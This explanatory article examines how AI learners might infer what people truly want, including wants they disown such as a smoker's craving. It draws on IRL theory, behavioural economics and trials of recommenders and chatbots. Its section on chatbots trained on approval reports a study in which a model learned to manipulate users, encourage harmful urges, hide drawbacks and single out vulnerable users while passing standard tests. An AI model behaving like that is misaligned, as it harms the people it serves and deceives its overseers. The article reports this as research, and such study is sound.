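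Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy will do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. (Their policies involve no chance, but they note that the same setting can imitate random behaviour such as Mara's.)

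All four of these descriptions fit her record:

| What Mara wants | How her wants become behaviour | Evenings she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking more than abstaining | She usually picks what she wants more | 8 in 10 |
| Abstaining more than smoking | Cues override her preference on most evenings | 8 in 10 |
| Nothing at all | She smokes on most evenings whatever she wants | 8 in 10 |
| Abstaining more than smoking | She usually picks what she wants less | 8 in 10 |

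People seriously disagree about whether the first or second row describes addicted smokers. The bottom two rows are absurd, but nothing in her record rules them out.

A learner that acts on a guess could do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Suppose cigarettes on the list are worth 1 to Mara and their absence −1, or the reverse. A wrong guess gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case, and no other method could guarantee less.

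### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces Mara's policy, so no program for a pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.

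The absurd pairs are hardly longer than that. "She wants nothing and does this anyway" is the policy plus a line or two of code. So is "she wants exactly what she does", with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise. Both are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. A learner can also take a sensible pair, reverse the sign of every reward and add a minus sign to the planner. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it attributes the opposite wants to her.

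These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict them to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that a sensible explanation has to include the strength of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The learner would be no better off if the conjecture were false, because a sensible explanation that was as simple as the absurd ones would still not stand out.

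People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. So inference is still possible despite the theorem, but a learner that decides Mara is compelled has used an assumption that did not come from her behaviour.

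Evidence about how Mara reaches a decision might supply part of what is missing. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She might call because she wants his money and her cards make a win likely, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence suggests that she will lose. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which motive she had. For Mara, the equivalent would be knowing whether she orders cigarettes after thinking about her evening or after smelling smoke. But the observer would still have to know what the parts of the process mean, because brain signals aren't labelled with the desires behind them.

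### Assuming that people give in to temptation

Evans and colleagues show how much an explicit assumption can add. Their learner considers many possible agents, which differ in how much they value each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future and how randomly they choose. Some agents do not discount the future, some discount it without expecting to, and some foresee that they will. The learner starts by giving equal probability to all parameter values within set ranges, then updates on the moves it sees.

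The discounting is hyperbolic, meaning a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the steepness. With k at 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count for about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the $100. Present bias reverses plans in the same way.

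In the donut example, the agent's route is as informative about its preferences as its destination is. The short way to the vegetarian café passes a donut shop. An agent that does not foresee temptation takes the short way and ends up eating donuts, while one that foresees it takes a longer way that avoids the shop. An agent that prefers donuts would have little reason to take the detour. From two donut visits and one detour, the learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café.

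That is only a slight lean, and it shrinks if the learner expects more randomness in the agent's choices. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. So the learner and the human judges agreed mostly in being unsure.

People were more likely to infer temptation when they knew more about the agent. In one test, 120 people had already seen the agent choose the café twice and knew that it had accurate beliefs about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In a further test, 71 people explained a single episode without this background. They more often suggested that the agent had false beliefs or simply liked one donut shop more than the other, and the learner's ranking was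 similar. Temptation explains the agent's walk only if the agent values the café enough to set out for it but not enough to keep walking, and few combinations of values meet both conditions.

Suppose a cigarette gives Mara pleasure worth 3 and does later harm H, which she multiplies by b in the evening. She smokes if H is below 3/b, and she breaks her earlier plan by smoking if H is also above 3. That range is 3 to 6 if b is 0.5, but only 3 to about 3.33 if b is 0.9, the value Gruber and Koszegi used. If a learner starts with every value of H equally likely and observes only that she smoked, it will assign a 50% chance that she broke her plan if b is 0.5, but a 10% chance if b is 0.9. A learner that assumes only a mild bias will tend to conclude that smokers like smoking, unless it has other evidence about the harm or their plans.

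Evans and colleagues tested their learner against human judgement, and they say that finding a different standard is a priority for later work. Agreement with human judges is reassuring if the aim is to interpret behaviour as people do. But it may only mean that the learner and the judges share the normative assumption that an agent really prefers whatever it would choose without discounting.

### Two systems and one donut

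Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead gives separate reward functions to the two systems that psychologists often distinguish, a fast, automatic System 1 and a slower, deliberate System 2. System 2 makes the decision, but departing from the option with the highest System 1 reward incurs a control cost, equal to a number c times the System 1 reward given up.

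In Peysakhovich's example, a donut is worth 1 to System 1 and −1 to System 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to System 1 and 1 to System 2. For a snack eaten now, kale scores 1 − c and the donut scores −1, so the person takes the kale only if c is 2 or less. If the snack is for tomorrow, System 1 cares less about it, so the penalty for overruling System 1 is smaller. With the discount factors from his simulation, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, the limit on c rises to 3.3. Somebody with a c of 3 would order kale for tomorrow but eat a donut today.

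Peysakhovich then simulated agents of this kind on a grid with one donut and one smoothie, recorded 50 noisy walks from each starting square, and gave several learners the recordings and the true discount factors. The standard IRL learner inferred that the agents liked donuts, because agents that started near the donut ate it. Learners with the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 liked them.

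But a learner that correctly models a person as two systems can still fail if it is wrong about System 1's foresight. A System 1 with foresight expects System 2 to overrule it later, while one without foresight always expects to get its way from the next step onwards. When Peysakhovich's learner assumed no foresight but the agents had it, the learner drew the wrong conclusion, just as standard IRL had. When it made the opposite error, it still inferred the right order of preferences. Peysakhovich considers it an open question which assumption fits people, though he finds the one without foresight more plausible. His results suggest that this assumption is also riskier, at least in this one simulated world.

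The model gives a clear answer about what is good for the person only if System 2's reward is her true one, as Peysakhovich acknowledges. This normative assumption favours whichever part of her deliberates. In Mara's case, it leads to the same conclusion as the discounting view. But if the learner applied it to the woman with anorexia who desperately wanted to eat but could not allow herself to, the learner could find that only System 1 wanted food and treat not eating as her real goal.

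Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a wider range of errors on simulated people, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. A learner often made worse inferences by treating a systematically biased person as rational with some random error than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial probabilities. A learner that identified the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed random error.

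Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. For example, if the learner knows that Mara's b is 0.5 and sees her smoke tonight after planning not to, it can infer that the later harm lies between 3 and 6. From a smoker without the bias who orders cigarettes every day, it can infer only that the harm to him is below 3. But the learner must already know the type of bias, which Mara's evenings do not reveal.

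### Learners that know the bias, and people who are still learning

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a learner can remain too uncertain about a person's reward function to act on it, even if it knows exactly how she discounts the future and can watch her for ever. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the later benefit is 30, with hyperbolic discounting at k = 1. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so she joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she does not exercise.

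A hypothetical man who enjoys being a member but gets nothing from exercise could behave in the same way as she does, even though his wants are quite different. Both expect to stick to their plans.

| | Woman who wants to be fit | Man who likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | +30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, beforehand | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
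| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise (+13) | Join and go home (+1) |

The gaps in value between options are the same for both people at every step, so the softmax rule predicts the same choices for them. To help, a learner would need to book her a trainer and leave him alone, but it could never tell them apart from their visits.

Mara's quitting programme is ambiguous in the same way. She may have paid because she wanted to be free of cigarettes and then reversed her plan, or because signing up made her feel better about herself. A different offer can sometimes distinguish these explanations. If joining committed a person to exercising, the woman would still value the membership at +1, but the man would value it at only 1 − 1/2 = +0.5. A deposit that Mara forfeits by smoking would help for the same reason. Yet Skalse and Abate show that for any reward function, in nearly every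 environment with a fixed end point, some rival reward function predicts the same behaviour but makes a different plan best. The exception is when the learner plans with the discount the person herself applies to the next step. Their proof does not show that the rival is always plausible, so a learner with sensible expectations about what people want could often dismiss it.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a predictor that watches someone who chooses badly at first and improves. If the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, the predictor can identify her best option just by assuming that it is whatever she did last. It cannot in general recover how much better that option is than the others, but it can if her own estimates converge on the truth, she chooses by the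 softmax rule, and the scale of the rewards is set by convention. It is still unproven whether a predictor of such a person can match her pattern of choices equally well.

A learner that applied this to Mara would copy her most recent choices, assuming that her choices improve with practice. That assumption may suit someone exploring kinds of film. With addiction, choices can get worse over time, since in Bernheim and Rangel's model past use makes unwanted use more likely. For a smoker who fits this model, the earliest choices might be the better guide. The result also identifies only the best option, so it could not provide the preference strengths that a partial discount requires.

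### Adding Mara's remark and her fee

Mara's testimony can help the learner distinguish between interpretations that fit her evening behaviour equally well. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that she disowns her craving and 0.5 that she is content with it. It then updates on each piece of evidence in turn, as it would for the tea drinker. The figures are made up.

| Evidence | Probability if she disowns the craving | Probability if she is content | Ratio | Probability that she disowns it, after this evidence |
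|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes on 8 evenings in 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Says she regrets smoking | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Pays for a quitting programme | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.9 |

The smoking doesn't change the odds that the person disowns the craving, because it is equally likely whether they do or not. The remark multiplies the odds by 1.5, from even to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6. The fee then multiplies them by 6, to 9 to 1. The payment is strong evidence because so few contented smokers would pay for a programme, even though fewer than a third of people who disown their cravings would.

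If the learner gives a disowned craving a weight of 0.5 and any other craving a weight of 1, it can average the two weights according to the probability that the craving is disowned. After the remark, the average weight is 0.7, and the learner buys the cigarettes because 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1, which is positive. After the fee, the average falls to 0.55, and it doesn't buy them because 3 × 0.55 − 2 = −0.35.

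Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether Mara disowns her craving, her remark is no further evidence of whether she will pay, which is often false. Suppose everybody who pays for a programme also says that they regret smoking. The remark then adds no evidence beyond the fee, so the combined ratio is 6 instead of 9, and the probability is 0.86 instead of 0.9. This error is small, but repeated remarks can produce a much larger one. If Mara repeats her remark on ten mornings and the learner counts each one as fresh evidence, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and reaches a probability of 0.98 without the fee, although ten repetitions of a habitual remark may be little more evidence than one.

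### Where the numbers come from

The learner has no neutral way to obtain the table's 0.6, the share of contented smokers who say they regret smoking. Surveys give only the total share of smokers who express regret. If half of all smokers disown their cravings, the table implies a total of 75 per cent. The total would be the same if 75 per cent of each group expressed regret, and then a smoker's regret would be no evidence of disownment. To measure the groups separately, researchers would need smokers they already knew to be content, and they would have to decide what contentment is before they could find them. Chan and colleagues study simulated people for a similar reason. Nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function, so researchers with a wrong theory of how people report their wants would never find out.

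The learner's theory of addiction therefore affects its inference through these probabilities. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner regrets her habit and pays to reduce it while still preferring to smoke tonight. A designer who accepts their theory would expect smokers who are right to smoke to make the remark and pay the fee as often as other smokers do. Another designer might think that contented smokers usually say what others expect and sometimes sign up to please their families.

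| Designer's assumption | Remark | Fee | Probability that she disowns it | Average craving weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smokers rarely pay to quit | 0.9 against 0.6 | 0.3 against 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Leaves them off |
| Contented smokers often yield to pressure | 0.9 against 0.9 | 0.3 against 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Buys |
| Contented smokers regret and pay as often as others | 0.9 against 0.9 | 0.3 against 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Buys |

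Mara has said and done the same things in every row. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the likelihood of any behaviour, given what a person wants, has no definite value until somebody assigns probabilities to the ways wants turn into behaviour.

Even the row for her smoking depends on an assumption about how often each kind of smoker abstains. Suppose the designer thinks that contented smokers abstain on 5 evenings in 100, and those who disown the craving on 20. Smoking on eight evenings out of ten is then about four times as likely for someone who disowns the craving, so the probability that she disowns it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 before she gives any testimony. Her two evenings without a cigarette would be almost as strong evidence as the fee.

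### Saying what is expected

*Alignment Revisited* (2025), summarising research in economics and marketing, notes that people's descriptions of their own preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. Most smokers know the socially desirable answer to a question about smoking. Mara might give it sincerely, because she believes that she ought to wish the craving away and mistakes that belief for the wish.

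*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they wanted with what they rewarded, though its data concern chatbot replies rather than addiction. In the study, 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them, then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as rough textual measures of the seven qualities were. Ratings can also misrepresent what people want, since someone can reward a long answer and be no better informed. Still, a questionnaire covers only what its designer thought to include, so one that asked Mara about her health and her money would miss the conversations with the tobacconist.

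In the same study, Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person and could estimate individual differences only poorly. Information about the person improved predictions of later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. A learner may find out more about Mara from data on smokers in general than from a few conversations with her. That would be a problem for the disownment test, which depends on how one smoker differs from another with an equal craving.

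Counsellors sort testimony more finely than "regrets" and "does not regret". Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) gives a language model a set of labels for what clients say about smoking. The labels cover desire, ability, reasons, need, commitment, readiness to act and steps already taken, each for or against change. A learner could attach a separate likelihood ratio to each label, with a low one for desire and a high one for steps taken. Mara's fee would count as a step, but her remark would probably go under desire for change, because the scheme has no label for an attitude to the craving itself.

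### The moment of asking

Craving can change what people say about a drug, as it did for the patients who valued an extra dose more highly just before their medication than just after it. The learner can allow for this by using different probabilities of expressing regret for each time of day. Suppose that in the evening 40 per cent of those who disown their cravings would say they regret smoking, but only 10 per cent of the contented would. An evening expression of regret would then multiply the odds by 4, compared with 1.5 (0.9/0.6) for a morning one. If Mara expresses regret in the morning, the learner's probability that she disowns her cravings rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If she then expresses none in the evening, the odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.9 and the probability returns to 0.5.

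Another approach is to treat the person's preferences at one moment as authoritative. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure of reflective endorsement, which it classes as a meta-preference. The measure is how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of an interaction, judged by the preferences she has at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer that the interaction had gone differently in some readily available way, and the designer sets a limit on how much is allowed.

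For Mara, the result depends on when the interaction ends. At breakfast she will probably wish the cigarettes had not been on the list, and at eleven at night she may not. A distant end point removes that problem, but then someone whom the interaction had changed, like the conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, would score as fully satisfied.

### Questions that create the answer

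Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. They also describe an experiment in which researchers argued with participants about which of their choices were rational, and some participants changed their minds. They conclude that a learner cannot simply adopt a person's own account of her rationality, since that account depends partly on how the subject was raised.

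A transcript in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024) shows how this could happen with a smoker. The client smokes a little less than a pack a day and tells his therapist that he could quit if he wanted to, but does not really want to at the moment. When the therapist asks how ready he is to try, on a scale from one to ten, he answers that he could maybe be convinced and asks whether he could try anything that would make him want to quit.

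That sounds like a second-order desire, since he is asking how to acquire a desire he lacks. But he had not mentioned it before the therapist's question. He may have had the wish all along and needed a chance to say so, or he may have been looking for a polite answer. A learner would class him with Mara if it recorded only his last reply, and as content if it recorded only his earlier one.

Some interviewers are also supposed to lead in one direction. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) describes a chatbot instructed to help smokers with conflicting feelings, to guide them towards positive change if and when they are ready, and to lead the conversation gradually towards ambivalence. This is sensible for a counsellor, whose clients benefit if talking about change helps to bring it about, but it makes the conversation poor evidence for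 a value learner, because a contented smoker will also express some regret if a skilled interviewer keeps looking for it. In the Bayesian calculation, the interview raises the probability of regret among contented smokers towards the probability for other smokers, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), however, cites findings that prompting consumers to reflect can make their reports of their preferences more accurate, and that reflection can improve doctors' diagnoses. Researchers can check a diagnosis against the right answer, but the accuracy of a consumer's report is harder to interpret. If it means predicting what people later choose, then Mara's most accurate report would be that she likes to smoke.

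### Language models as interviewers

Several researchers have used language models to hold the kind of conversation a value learner would need. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system based on the view that people often construct their preferences while thinking about them, rather than having them ready to report.

The user names a value, such as respectful behaviour, and comments on a varied sample of things an AI agent has done. A language model reads the comments, guesses which features the user relies on, and suggests others the user might consider. The user replies, and can repeat the process if the discussion has changed his mind. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. Another language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases, so the conversation serves as the reward model.

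Blair and colleagues tried this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent that picked apples in a shared orchard was respectful to its neighbours. In the other, nine decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system predicted their judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. People differed widely in what they counted as respectful, which suggests that the dialogue captured individual views.

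Participants judged the 50 test cases after talking with the system. If the conversation changed their views, it also changed their test answers, and a model that had read the conversation was well placed to predict them. This is not much of a problem for Blair and colleagues, who think reflection is meant to form preferences. It would be a problem for a learner meant to infer whether Mara disowned her craving before anybody asked. The participants were also judging how an agent should behave, not describing desires of their own that they would rather lose, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to cases like hers.

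A designer might skip the interview and ask a language model what a person like Mara would prefer, or how likely a contented smoker is to pay for a quitting programme. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in such judgements, which vary with the wording of the question and the choice of model. It recommends checking them against human judgements where possible, and notes that even a consistent model might assign values the person would reject. People are inconsistent too, so the model should be judged by whether it is worse than the people it stands in for. With the figures used for Mara, the inconsistency need not be large to matter, because the learner's decision about the shopping list depends on the fee alone. If a model put the share of contented smokers who pay at 0.05 under one wording and 0.2 under another, the probability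 that she disowns her craving would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7, close to the two-thirds at which the decision reverses.

The learner can also learn from inconsistency by provoking it deliberately. It could ask Mara on some days what she would be glad to lose if the craving went, and on others what she would miss. If she wishes the craving away in response to both questions, the wording probably did not create the wish. If her answer changes with the question, the learner should trust neither answer much and keep the ratio for her remarks close to 1.

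## Recommenders and chatbots that act on what people disown

Recommendation feeds and chatbots already act on guesses about what people want, based mostly on clicks, viewing time and ratings. A click looks the same whether a person welcomes the desire behind it or wishes it were gone. Several experiments and one model show how people are affected when a system serves whatever draws them. One large trial tested a recommender that instead serves what people would ideally want.

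### Feeds that follow the pull

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

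In the model, a user watches one item after another and has two selves. Her considered self gets a value v from each item while its interest lasts, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the probability that its interest continues is q. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item she has just seen. With probability p it wants one more, and then she watches the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The considered self can leave only when the impulsive self isn't pulling, so a visit has two parts:

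expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she is glad to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If the expected value is below zero, she stays away. Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Feed | Items she is glad to watch | Items after she has had enough | Session length | Value to her |
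|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| Content that holds her interest longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | +7 |
| More moreish content (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with (p = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform can't distinguish the second row from the third by counting items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. Engagement climbs steadily up to that setting, and if the platform raises moreishness any further, one of its heaviest users quits.

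Removing all gripping content would also be a mistake, because it is often better content. Suppose v rises by 0.4 times p. The best feed for the user then has a p of 0.5 and is worth 6 to her, compared with 5 for a feed with no pull. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches nearly 19 items and gains nothing. A learner that gave zero weight to the impulsive self's wants would still choose the feed with a p of 0.5, because the more gripping items are also worth more to the considered self.

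The model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones, the same normative assumption Peysakhovich made about System 2. It also assumes that the user knows what an average visit is worth to her. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep visiting a feed that makes her worse off, so the model's floor of zero holds only for people who predict their own use accurately.

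### How much phone use would people rather do without?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this in a 2020 experiment, published in 2022. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Other participants could set daily limits for each app that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89 per cent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing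 to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, whereas someone who planned consistently would not pay for it.

Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31 per cent reduction. But the estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A platform that cut everyone's feed by a third would therefore take too much from some people and far too little from others.

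The harm per hour is smaller than these figures suggest. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Unwanted use of 48 minutes a day adds up to nearly 17 hours in that time, so each unwanted hour cost about 28 cents. Unless people's free time is worth almost nothing, those hours must have been nearly as good as whatever would have replaced them, which counts against treating disowned use as worthless. Participants whom the researchers paid to cut down reported fewer signs of addiction and better concentration, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

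Before the experiment, about 42 per cent of participants expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. If the group with limits was typical, at least three in ten people set limits without having expressed such a wish. Perhaps some people who would welcome restraint don't say so when asked a general question. But the researchers also walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and some of the demand may have come from that help. The researchers think offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

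The participants answered a Facebook advertisement early in the pandemic, and short videos have since become much more common. Reweighting the sample to match the US population raised the estimate of unwanted use.

### Recommending what people ideally want

The limits in that experiment did not change the feeds themselves. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, changed the recommender's objective. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train models that predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other posts.

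In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. The system then recommended one of ten articles they had not seen. Depending on their group, this was the article they would actually most want, the one they would ideally most want, or a random one. The "ideal" system was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the "actual" system was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles.

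| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Following people's ideals reduced clicks by nearly a quarter and enjoyment somewhat, but it improved every other measure in the table. A company that earns its money from clicks would notice the drop in clicks before it noticed the improvements.

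The trial was in some ways easier than a real platform would be. The only alternative was an article picked at random from the same ten, so the recommended article had weak competition. Everybody then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, but on a real site the 60 per cent who passed over the improving article would have got nothing from it. "Better off" also meant how people said they felt straight after reading, and an article on personal finance may produce that feeling without improving anyone's finances.

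The training data helps to explain why ideals did so well. Among people for whom the two systems picked different articles, the one picked for their ideals scored 4.4 points lower on what they actually wanted, on a 100-point scale, and 14.8 points higher on what they ideally wanted. A learner that treated the two scales as comparable would pick the ideal article unless it gave actual wants more than about 77 per cent of the weight. These people gave up little by switching, but Mara would give up much more, because her pull towards a cigarette is far stronger than most people's pull towards gossip.

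The trial also probably didn't test disownment. Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. But their question was about the article rather than the desire to read it. Someone can ideally want to read a sober report on the budget and still be happy that she likes gossip. The result therefore supports giving more weight to people's aspirations, but it supports giving less weight to their cravings only when they mind having them.

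One finding suggests that what people read may change what they want. Among participants who would not have chosen the recommended article but read it anyway, those who got the "ideal" one said they were more likely to read similar articles in future. If this result held up, it would meet George's condition that limiting a person's options should change her preferences in a way she prefers. But the researchers had not predicted it, and the statistical evidence for it was borderline.

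### Chatbots trained on approval

A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click, since it records how someone feels at that moment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

In one set of conversations, the user felt a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking a drug, and approved of replies that supported the urge. The chatbot behaved almost entirely responsibly before training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users and sometimes advising them on how to go ahead. In another set, the user was unsure whether to try something like smoking for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed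 it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call this second set-up unrealistic.

They then changed the mix of users so that only a few rewarded bad advice. Even when those few made up 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. It recognised them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or relied on it too much. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

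The researchers wrote the users' reactions, so the experiment shows that a chatbot will learn through training to find users who reward it for feeding a habit, if such users exist, but not how many real people would do so. Mara might well be one of them on a bad evening. She would approve of being told that one cigarette won't hurt, and her approval would go into the training data without the regret she feels the next morning.

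Williams and colleagues also show that a model can learn to pick out vulnerable people from small cues in a conversation. A learner that discounted disowned cravings would need much the same skill. How it used that skill would depend on what its designers rewarded.

### A companion people like less and want more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 UK adults. The researchers added or subtracted a pattern in the internal activity of a larger Llama model to adjust, by degrees, how warm and personal it was. The relationship-seeking versions joked, disclosed things about themselves and claimed feelings and experiences, while the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

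In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their emotional lives or about politics. At the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

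Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their sadness rose over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had talked with those versions rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher than people who had talked with the relationship-avoiding ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

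The researchers interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, as in incentive-sensitisation theory. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The changes were small. The engagement rating of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model and some sadness would be normal. The classification also used only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved could count as showing signs of dependency.

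Nobody asked participants whether they minded wanting the AI, which is an important gap for a value learner. Many planned to seek more of it, which looks like endorsement. A learner that discounted only disowned wants would give this new one full weight. One that compared liking with wanting would have a reason to discount it, though only a slight one on these figures.

Some companies now let users choose between friendly and businesslike personalities. That gives people more control, but Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Someone who chose a personality on the first day would be choosing when warmth is most attractive.

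### Reassurance on demand

A chatbot can also reinforce a compulsion. Many people with OCD repeatedly ask others whether they have done something wrong or are in danger. The answer calms them for a while. In the long term, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, it helps maintain the symptoms, because the person never learns that the feared outcome would not have happened even without reassurance.

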